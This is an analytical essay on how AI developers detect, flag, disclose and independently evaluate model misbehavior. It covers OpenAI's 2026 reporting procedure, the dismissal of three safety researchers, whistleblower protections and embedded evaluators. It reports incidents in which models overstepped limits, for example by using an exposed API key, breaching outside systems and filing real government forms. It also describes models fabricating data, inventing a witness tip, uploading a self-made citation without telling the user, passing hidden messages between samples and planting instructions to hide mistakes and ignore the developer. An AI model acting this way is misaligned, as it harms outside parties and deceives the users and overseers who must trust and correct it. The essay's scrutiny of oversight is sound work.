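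This also limits how much public anonymity can encourage candour. A responder worried about her job fears her managers more than she fears the readers of a technical report, and her managers can find out who she is. A rule against using her account to discipline her would protect her, but OpenAI mentions no such rule. It does say that outside lawyers took part in the response and that CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. American companies often hire experts through their lawyers to keep the work confidential in court, though OpenAI does not say that this was its purpose. Either way, a company's lawyers act for the company, and an employee who understands that has a reason to be careful with them.

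OpenAI's report is also uneven in whose decisions it describes. The only human judgement it reports in any detail is the advice of the staff on call. Its account of early July says the problem was "not apparent" to OpenAI's leaders, and it doesn't attribute the restart, or the choice to let so many workloads share credentials, to anyone. A reader looking for somebody to blame will find only the staff on call, which is unfair to them even though they aren't named, because they are probably the least powerful people in the account and OpenAI leaves out their reasons.

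So the omissions probably protect candour a little and shield decision-makers a good deal more. How much more depends on what OpenAI publishes from the separate review of its response process. The August report was a sensible first instalment if OpenAI goes on to publish, without names, the reasons for the decisions of May, June and July. If it publishes only new procedures, outsiders won't be able to tell whether they address what went wrong.

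## How AI companies let staff flag model incidents

OpenAI's August plan set out when on-call staff should pause a run. On 16 September 2026 the company published a second procedure, which lets any employee start an inquiry into something a model did. Parts of it resemble the *blameless reviews* long used in the software industry, which are written analyses of a failure in which reviewers look for causes in systems and assume that staff acted reasonably on what they knew.

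### How software companies review an outage

John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the practice widely known with *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), which borrows a good deal from Dekker. An Etsy engineer whose action had contributed to an outage gave a detailed account of what she did and when, what effects she saw, and what she had expected and assumed. In return, the company promised not to punish her. Allspaw reasoned, much as Marx did, that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, which makes the next failure more likely. Etsy still expected the engineer to help design the repair and teach her colleagues, since she knew more about the mistake than anyone else.

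*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a handbook by Google engineers on running large services, describes a fuller routine. Teams review an event if it involves downtime beyond a set threshold, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer, a slow recovery, or a monitoring failure. They agree on these criteria in advance, and anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a review. Fixed triggers make a review less threatening, because staff will treat it as an accusation if managers order one only when they are annoyed with somebody.

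Under Google's criteria, OpenAI's 4 July outage would have called for a review even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face, because responders had to step in. If OpenAI had written a review before the restart, the leaders of incident response might have learned about the message board.

The handbook includes an example review of a fictional outage, in which a search engine for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after someone discovers a new sonnet. The review gives a summary, the effect on users, the root causes, the trigger, how staff noticed and fixed the outage, and a timeline. Its lessons include where the team got lucky, which helps identify near misses. Each corrective step has an owner and, where work remains, a bug-tracker number, so managers can see whether anyone has done it. Senior engineers check whether the analysis goes deep enough and whether the repairs have the right priority.

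Critics object that a blameless review can hide repeated negligence. If ten reviews refer only to "the on-call engineer" and assume good intentions, readers may not notice that the same person skipped the same check in all ten. Blameless reviews can also protect a manager who refuses the same repair after every outage.

Defenders reply that the promise covers only what someone says in the review. A manager who sees careless work outside the review can still deal with it in the ordinary way. Tracking the repairs also creates some accountability, because a named person is responsible for each overdue repair. These replies answer the objection about the manager better than the one about the engineer. In a small team, the company may learn of the engineer's habit only through the review, and must then either ignore it or break its promise. The best a company can do is say in advance which conduct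 the promise doesn't cover, such as forging a containment check.

### OpenAI's procedure, step by step

Model misbehavior can be harder to notice than an outage because it may appear in only one of a million transcripts. A company therefore needs whoever notices it to speak up, and it needs rules for what happens next. By OpenAI's own description, its disclosures were ad hoc until September. It often waited until it had several cases to publish together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

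In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company promised to develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. In a statement to Gizmodo, it denied that its legal team had discouraged anyone from investigating.

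Under OpenAI's new procedure, any employee may flag a case for possible publication. The flag starts a process with a deadline for each step. Safety and alignment staff investigate what happened and what remains uncertain, and decide whether to publish and which facts to share. They also check whether the model affected anyone outside the company who should be told privately first. Outlook India's *You Are Freed*, which follows OpenAI's wording closely, describes them as technical staff.

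The case then goes on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that these have no fixed timetable.

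OpenAI therefore sorts cases by how much work remains before publication, not by how dangerous the behaviour was. It says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). A slow track makes sense here because publishing details before a victim has closed its security holes could invite another attack. But it leaves the most serious cases without a deadline, and reviewers who don't want to publish a case can usually find a reason to call it complex. OpenAI aims to issue an initial notice early, before the investigation ends, which would limit the problem if it keeps to that aim.

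If reviewers overrule an OpenAI employee who thinks the company should disclose a case, the employee can take it to senior leadership. This is better than having no way to escalate, but the leaders may be the people who don't want to hear about it.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, describe such a case. Months before the July attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The attack makes their warning look prescient, though it would be useful to know how many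 other warnings the executives were receiving. Even so, a review of the safety team could not fairly record this as a miss by the staff, because these employees had already done what the September procedure recommends to people who are overruled.

### Who is protected, and who reviews the reviewers

The headings in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* cover the kinds of case the company will report, the first six cases, the disclosure process and the contents of each report. None of the detailed press accounts of the framework mentions protection for the person who flags a case. However, OpenAI promises in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith.

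That promise may not be enough for the engineer who misread a log on Monday. If she flags the case on Thursday, she is also reporting her own mistake. Her employer could discipline her for the misreading rather than for the flag, and claim to have kept its promise. To speak freely, she would need a *protected report*, which by rule her employer cannot use to punish her, or can use only in narrow cases.

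Press accounts also don't name anyone who would take over when the reviewing teams' own work is in question, which will happen often. If the safety team's monitor overlooked a message board for three weeks, for example, the same team would investigate and decide whether to tell the public. An employee who distrusts that arrangement might do better under the policy on raising concerns. Under that policy, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, safety concerns go to subject experts and senior leaders, and potentially to a board committee. It is unclear whether the experts come from outside the company.

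OpenAI has another channel for safety incidents, a response plan under which automated monitoring, staff or users can raise one, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. So an engineer with one strange log could reasonably use any of three channels. A company that wants early warnings should accept her report through any of them and move it to the right place itself.

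### The six incidents published in September

OpenAI released six cases with the procedure. The dates below are when it discovered them, as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives them.

| Discovered in 2026 | What the models did |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents working together could not open each other's files, so they put a workbook on public file-hosting sites. Their instructions were to use only local files. |
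| 25 May | Asked about earnings in a California county, a model found an exposed API key (a password for software) and used it without permission. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. |
| 25 May | A model correctly answered a question about large lakes. Asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it, and did not tell the user. |
| 25 May | Models used an internal software repository to pass messages between training samples that OpenAI meant to keep separate. |
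| 9 July | During training of GPT-5.6 Sol, several copies wrote instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from the user. |
| 9 August | An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. |

The summaries in the last two cases are notes a model writes so it can continue a long task after its working memory fills up. An instruction hidden in these notes can affect everything the model does afterwards.

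Most of these cases did little or no harm outside OpenAI, so they are a good test of whether the company will publish what it could easily have kept to itself. But OpenAI was slow to publish them, taking 38 days from discovery in the quickest case and 153 in the slowest. Neither would have met the new deadlines, which did not exist at the time.

The message-passing case appears to concern the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. If someone had flagged it on the day of discovery, and the September procedure had already applied, the twelve-day deadline would have fallen on about 10 June. OpenAI would have had to write down what it knew more than two weeks before the alert of 27 June. The leaders of incident response would then almost certainly have known about the board in July, although publication would not have fixed the package service. However, the reviewers might have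 put the case on the slowest track, or nobody might have flagged it.

Future reports are to cover what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI discovered it and how far it investigated. They will also include OpenAI's interpretation, the open questions and the steps it has taken or plans to take. The list, as given by Financial Express, is close to Google's template but lacks two important parts, an owner for each corrective step and an account of what staff saw and decided before the formal discovery. Without that account, readers wouldn't learn whether a colleague had raised the same problem a month earlier without result.

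### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the review covered more than 141,000 records and that Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Anthropic later brought in METR under an agreement that Anthropic says runs for eight weeks at first, compared with the two days that OpenAI initially allowed.

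On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions*, which included two cases involving American public bodies. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the matter. The August applications are harder to excuse than the May ones, because someone who had noticed the first batch could have prevented the second.

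In the other case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact details blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

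Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). That explanation fits the visa forms better than the murder tip. Anthropic's instructions for the web-page test forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not expressly rule out submitting forms, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Inventing a witness is bad behaviour under any instructions, but whoever wrote these also failed to address the most obvious way for a model on the live internet to affect other people.

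Anthropic says it will report new cases as it finds them. Press accounts of its October report don't describe a way for employees to start a review, or a deadline once a review has started. OpenAI does better on this point, at least in its stated policy. Anthropic's search of old transcripts is a useful supplement to any such process because it can find incidents that nobody noticed at the time.

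Less is public about Google and Meta, the other two large American developers. Frenkel and colleagues report that both have also disclosed models that escaped their test environments and attacked other systems. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga. Meta was among several developers that reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

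### Three delays and who is responsible for them

"Months late" can describe very different failures. The *detection delay* runs from the event until someone at the company recognises it. The *notification delay* runs from then until the company tells those affected, and the *publication delay* from then until it tells everyone else.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates for the Philadelphia tip. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the report came out on 9 October. The detection delay was 72 days, the notification delay was nine days and the publication delay was two days.

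Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. They had reason to complain, but almost all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip. Even a rule requiring notification on the day of discovery would have saved only nine of the 81 days the police waited.

It would be unfair to blame whoever was watching the test for the 72 days unless that person had been assigned to check what the model submitted and had some means of doing so. Anthropic stopped the test after the discovery and added a validation step for future ones, which suggests that no adequate check existed before. The people who designed and approved the test are responsible for the lack of a check, and they may include members of the safety team.

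Responsibility for the nine days depends on who had the tip and when. An engineer who found it and told nobody for a week would be responsible for that week. Once she had told her manager, responsibility for any further delay would fall on the managers, lawyers and executives who decide when to call the police. Anthropic, which also briefed the White House on the cases involving government bodies, has not said how much of the nine days fell into each stage. The two days before publication are too short a delay to hold anyone responsible for.

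Outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach of Australia's Medicare portal or slow to report it. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was among the outside parties that developers' agents reached. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, but the article doesn't say when OpenAI detected it. Staff may have found the breach on day 83 and told Australia the next day, which would be exemplary reporting but would suggest weak monitoring. They may also have found it in the first week and said nothing for eleven weeks, which would suggest that someone, probably senior, decided not to tell a government. Nobody should judge OpenAI's safety team on the 84 days alone.

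The total delay still matters to the victim. TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, so an agency that learns of a breach 84 days after it began has less than a week to save the earliest evidence.

Companies have a reason to be vague about these dates. Hoefer observes that a candid report of when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent another failure. But a company that publishes only the total invites readers to assume the worst about its staff.

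Deadlines can also lead staff to flag cases later. OpenAI's six or twelve days begin only after someone flags a case, so an engineer who dreads a rushed investigation can wait before flagging it. In terms of the threshold model, the deadline makes speaking up harder. Punishing people for long detection delays would be worse. Anthropic found its July cases by rereading old transcripts, and three of OpenAI's six cases have the same discovery date, which suggests that it may also have searched old records. Such searches turn up events that someone failed to notice at the time, so staff who are blamed for the delay have good reason to stop searching.

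### How many cases there are

OpenAI says its six reports are an initial set. They do not cover all known or ongoing cases, or the full range of severity, and OpenAI warns readers not to infer from them how often models misbehave. The company has not published how many cases employees have flagged, how many are on each track, or how many the reviewers decided not to disclose.

Outside counts of incidents vary. Frenkel and colleagues count about a dozen in which OpenAI's systems breached or tried to breach organisations, or otherwise acted without instructions. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He counts over 80 when he includes other documented instances. He does not explain how he separates one incident from another, and his firm sells security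 services, so the higher figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

The number of flags would be a better measure of whether staff feel able to speak up than the number of published incidents. Every quarter, a company could publish the number of flags, the number of cases on each track and the number of times leaders reversed the reviewers, without revealing anything about individual cases. A rise in flags could mean that models were behaving worse or that staff had become more willing to report. But a sudden fall just after the company had disciplined someone would more likely reflect reluctance to report than an improvement in the models.

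## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on 1 October 2026, two weeks after it invited every employee to flag misbehaving models. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, who tested whether models pursue aims their developer did not intend, had worked on the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

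OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and Korbak and Balesni believe the company dismissed them because of their safety work. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Most of the researchers' former colleagues presumably can't either, and they have to decide whether it is still safe to raise concerns.

### The leak inquiry

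All three wanted OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a *chain of thought*. Investigators used such text to work out why agents attacked Hugging Face. A model designed to do more of its thinking internally might be more capable but harder to check. According to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal this summer that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal.

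On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

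Neither side appears to dispute this sequence, but they disagree about what, if anything, the researchers did wrong. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They added details in interviews and in posts on X, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

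| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and removed company secrets first | Nothing specific to him |
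| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |

Wang writes that an executive gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked OpenAI to remove the access nearly a year before writing. She says the IT department did not, and that the executive's messages were mixed with her own in her inbox. The three researchers also mention a rumour that one of them shared a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

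OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. OpenAI cited a thorough investigation and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to argue the details in public. Employers often have good reasons for this, including the privacy of the people concerned and the risk of a defamation claim.

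In the letter, which is more cautious than the posts, the three describe unclear rules and frightened colleagues but don't directly accuse OpenAI of retaliation. Korbak makes that accusation in his post, and so does Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Neither man claims that a manager told him this was the reason.

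Many outsiders sided with the researchers because of what happened in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed two researchers that year over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible, but notes that OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had supposedly done. The 2024 case makes suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't establish what anyone did in 2026. Two days before the 2026 dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord promising outside scrutiny, which made it a poor time to punish safety advocacy quietly.

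By the end of November neither side appears to have published anything that would settle the facts.

### Judging each act under each version

Reason's questions about intent, the quality of the rule and what a comparable colleague would have done still help, because they identify the facts each case depends on.

Korbak agrees that he wrote to Greenblatt on Signal as well as on OpenAI's own chat system. If OpenAI had clearly told staff to use only its own system with METR, he knowingly broke a rule. That would probably call for a warning if he was arranging meetings, and a much more serious penalty if he was sharing model designs. But the researchers write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the investigation while they did the work, so the rule may not have existed when he sent the messages. OpenAI could apply the substitution test by finding out which other employees used Signal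 with METR, and what happened to them.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, but they also destroy evidence, including evidence that might have cleared him. The important fact is when each researcher turned the setting on. Someone who had used it for years was following a habit, perhaps a bad one for this work. A researcher who turned it on after hearing about the leak inquiry, or after a lawyer had told staff to preserve records, was probably hiding something. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI's lawyers may well have sent such an instruction, but nobody has reported one.

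If Balesni's account is right, he did nothing wrong in sharing the proposal, since he had permission and took the secrets out. He also says he discussed the work with a board member and a senior executive, and kept his managers informed. If he had permission but overlooked a sensitive detail, he made an honest error of the sort OpenAI says it forgives. If he deliberately left the design in so that Greenblatt would understand the danger, he knowingly broke a reasonable rule, and a panel would have to decide whether the danger justified it. Marx allows that some breaches are right, but Balesni would still need to explain why talking to the board was not enough.

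All three researchers deny being the source of the leak to the press, and they argue that the article damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, though an employee frustrated by slow negotiations might also have thought publicity would help. Someone who deliberately gave a reporter the design of an unreleased model would have intended both the act and its consequences, and so could not claim honest error. Their defence would have to be that the public needed to know.

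**The executive's email.** Wang describes an almost textbook case of honest error. She says the IT department left the executive's mail mixed with hers after she had asked for its removal, and most people in that position would eventually open the wrong message. She says she reported the mistake at once. If OpenAI held that report against her, her colleagues have learned not to report similar mistakes. Reading the executive's mail repeatedly and on purpose would be a different matter, and she says OpenAI told her she had done roughly that. OpenAI's server logs should help establish what happened, although they might not show whether she chose to open a message or her mail program displayed it automatically.

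OpenAI has said that the access itself wasn't the problem, which makes Wang's case harder to understand. The company may object to something she did with what she read, but it has not said what, and she denies sharing the material.

OpenAI's procedure is easier to criticise than its conclusion. Employers in California can, by default, dismiss people without giving a reason, so OpenAI may not have broken the law by putting nothing in writing. But an investigator who doesn't tell a suspect the specific allegation can't find out whether there is an innocent explanation. The three researchers say they never learned what information they had allegedly mishandled. If this is true, the investigation was less thorough than OpenAI claims, even if it reached the right conclusion.

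### Secret designs and unclear rules

OpenAI has a real interest in secrecy. A new model design may take months of expensive experiments to find, but a competitor might need only a few paragraphs to start copying it, and the company can't undo the leak. American trade-secret law also requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep their secrets, so tolerating casual disclosure could weaken a later claim in court. Anthropic, which has been more generous to outside evaluators, also excludes model architectures from what its staff should share with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high.

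The safety concern was about the design itself. An employee can report that an agent attacked a website without revealing how the model works, but she can hardly explain why a new design will make the model's reasoning unreadable without describing some of that design. The employees who could tell an outside expert the most about this problem therefore run the greatest risk of revealing too much about the design.

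Unclear rules make that risk worse, as the earlier threshold model shows. If an engineer assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 19 to a miss, she speaks up about anything with more than a 5% chance of being a real problem. Suppose that speaking up means calling an outside evaluator, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will later decide the call broke a rule and dismiss her, a loss she puts at 500. Her expected loss from dismissal is 10, whether or not her concern is correct. The threshold rises to (1 + 10)/(1 + 19), or 55%, so she keeps quiet even about a problem she thinks has a 50% chance of being real.

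All of this could be true even if the dismissals were fair. An honest colleague knows only that three people who talked to outside safety organisations lost their jobs over the handling of information, and that at least two of them say they had permission, so she has to guess which of her own habits resemble theirs. If OpenAI had instead caught someone selling designs and said so, she would put her own risk close to zero.

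OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's case by setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the three researchers asked. A useful rule would name the permitted channels and the information that is always off limits. It would also name someone who must answer questions quickly, and promise that employees who follow the answer won't be punished if it turns out to be wrong. The rule might be strict, but staff would find that easier to accept than learning of a rule only when they are dismissed.

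### Have the dismissals silenced anyone?

The direct evidence is thin. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this, but he is a party to the dispute and gave no names or numbers. The letter contains a similar claim.

Most of the other statements are predictions. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a post in which Wang warned that colleagues who raise concerns "could be next". Mowshowitz quotes Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, who told staff at OpenAI and other laboratories that their employer could dismiss them at any moment. These people understand the company well, but they are interpreting the dismissals from outside. Mowshowitz also observed that current employees had not commented. They may have been afraid,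 or they may not have known what happened and thought it wrong to guess.

No survey of laboratory staff from before and after the dismissals appears to exist, but there are some signs of how freely people spoke beforehand. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. The letter mentions 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition on slowing the development of advanced AI. However, a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a chilling effect on research about the risks of advanced AI two years before the dismissals (Fortune, 2024). Some of any fear among staff in October 2026 may therefore predate the dismissals.

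The critics' prediction is still reasonable, given how pilots in New Zealand and pipeline employees in Bellingham reacted to prosecution. OpenAI could test it by comparing how many flags staff raised under the September procedure in the weeks before and after 1 October. A better test would be an anonymous survey by an outside evaluator, asking staff whether they had recently kept a concern to themselves. Neither would be expensive, and OpenAI would benefit if the critics were wrong.

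### What protects a warning that turns out to be wrong

Several policies and laws forbid retaliation, but they cover different people, subjects and listeners.

| Protection | Who can use it | What the warning must concern | Who must receive it | Required belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | OpenAI staff | Concerns in general, including safety | Mainly the company's own channels | Good faith |
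| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2024 version | Anthropic staff | Suspected breaches of that policy | The officer in charge of it, anonymously if preferred | None stated |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Reasonable cause |
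| EU whistleblower directive with the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels or authorities, and the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to think it true |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Certain security lapses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, Congress or a superior, among others | Reasonable belief |

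All three statutory standards depend on what the employee had reason to believe at the time. They therefore avoid outcome bias, and an engineer who gives an honest warning on decent evidence is still protected if the danger turns out not to be real. An engineer who defensively forwards every blocked connection, without believing that any of them matters, is less well protected because she would struggle to show reasonable cause.

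SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant law for staff in San Francisco, but it is narrower than it first appears. It defines a catastrophic risk, broadly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A safety researcher who told a board member that unreadable reasoning could lead to such a disaster might be protected. The engineer with one strange log entry probably wouldn't be, unless she had reason to connect it to harm on that scale. Otherwise she would have to rely on OpenAI's own policy, or on California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably thought the company was breaking the law. In a 2024 open letter, which VentureBeat printed, current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protection concentrates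 on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

SB 53 is stronger on proof. An employee must show that a protected warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. If one of the three sued and got past the first step, OpenAI would have to produce evidence rather than simply cite a breach of trust. The Act also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made the report monthly on any investigation, and report the disclosures to directors and officers every quarter.

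But SB 53 does not list METR, Redwood or any other outside evaluator among the recipients of protected warnings, so on that point Korbak and Balesni would have to rely on what they told superiors inside OpenAI. The law still protects warnings to the attorney general, but his office is now suing OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported in November that he had blamed the attack on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. An employee who writes to him now may be supplying evidence against her employer, and she will probably find that more frightening than reporting to a neutral regulator.

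Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the punishment had another cause. European national courts enforce this rule, so it is of little practical use to most of OpenAI's safety staff in California. The federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would help them more, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

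Company policies can cover the small, uncertain concerns that these laws leave out. OpenAI has improved since 2024, when, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes, it removed contract terms that required departing employees to stay silent and allowed the company to cancel their stock options. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. But a company usually judges for itself whether it has kept such promises, which weakens them.

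### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The letter's first recommendation was that OpenAI keep its promise to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had welcomed the idea of giving them "employee-like access". Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The dispute is now about how much the assessors can see.

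Anthropic had announced its own arrangement with METR a month earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead let outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops and office space. The terms differ considerably from those OpenAI gave Apollo, a non-profit that tests whether models deceive their developers.

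| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls |
| Systems | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training results and unfinished models relevant to the four claims |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
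| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| What the company may remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and certain design details | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

METR may tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but would be hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides what is confidential and embarrassing facts are often confidential too. Anthropic's short list of categories gives it less room to interpret "confidential" broadly.

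Some evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. The company has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's other three agreements are also for particular jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of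 what Altman promised.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, is harsher. She told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first phase will last only a few months, so the next agreements will show whether OpenAI follows through.

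Apollo's most unusual term bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees sometimes misremember or repeat gossip, and they may talk more freely if a casual remark won't appear in a report the next month. It may do little harm for questions about code or training data, which Apollo can check, but it would be much more damaging in a review of how staff handled a warning. The important facts about the July attack include what the staff on call thought on 27 June and what the person who approved the restart had been told. There may be no written record of either. Under Apollo's rule, OpenAI could keep an engineer's account of them out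 of the public report by declining to attest to it.

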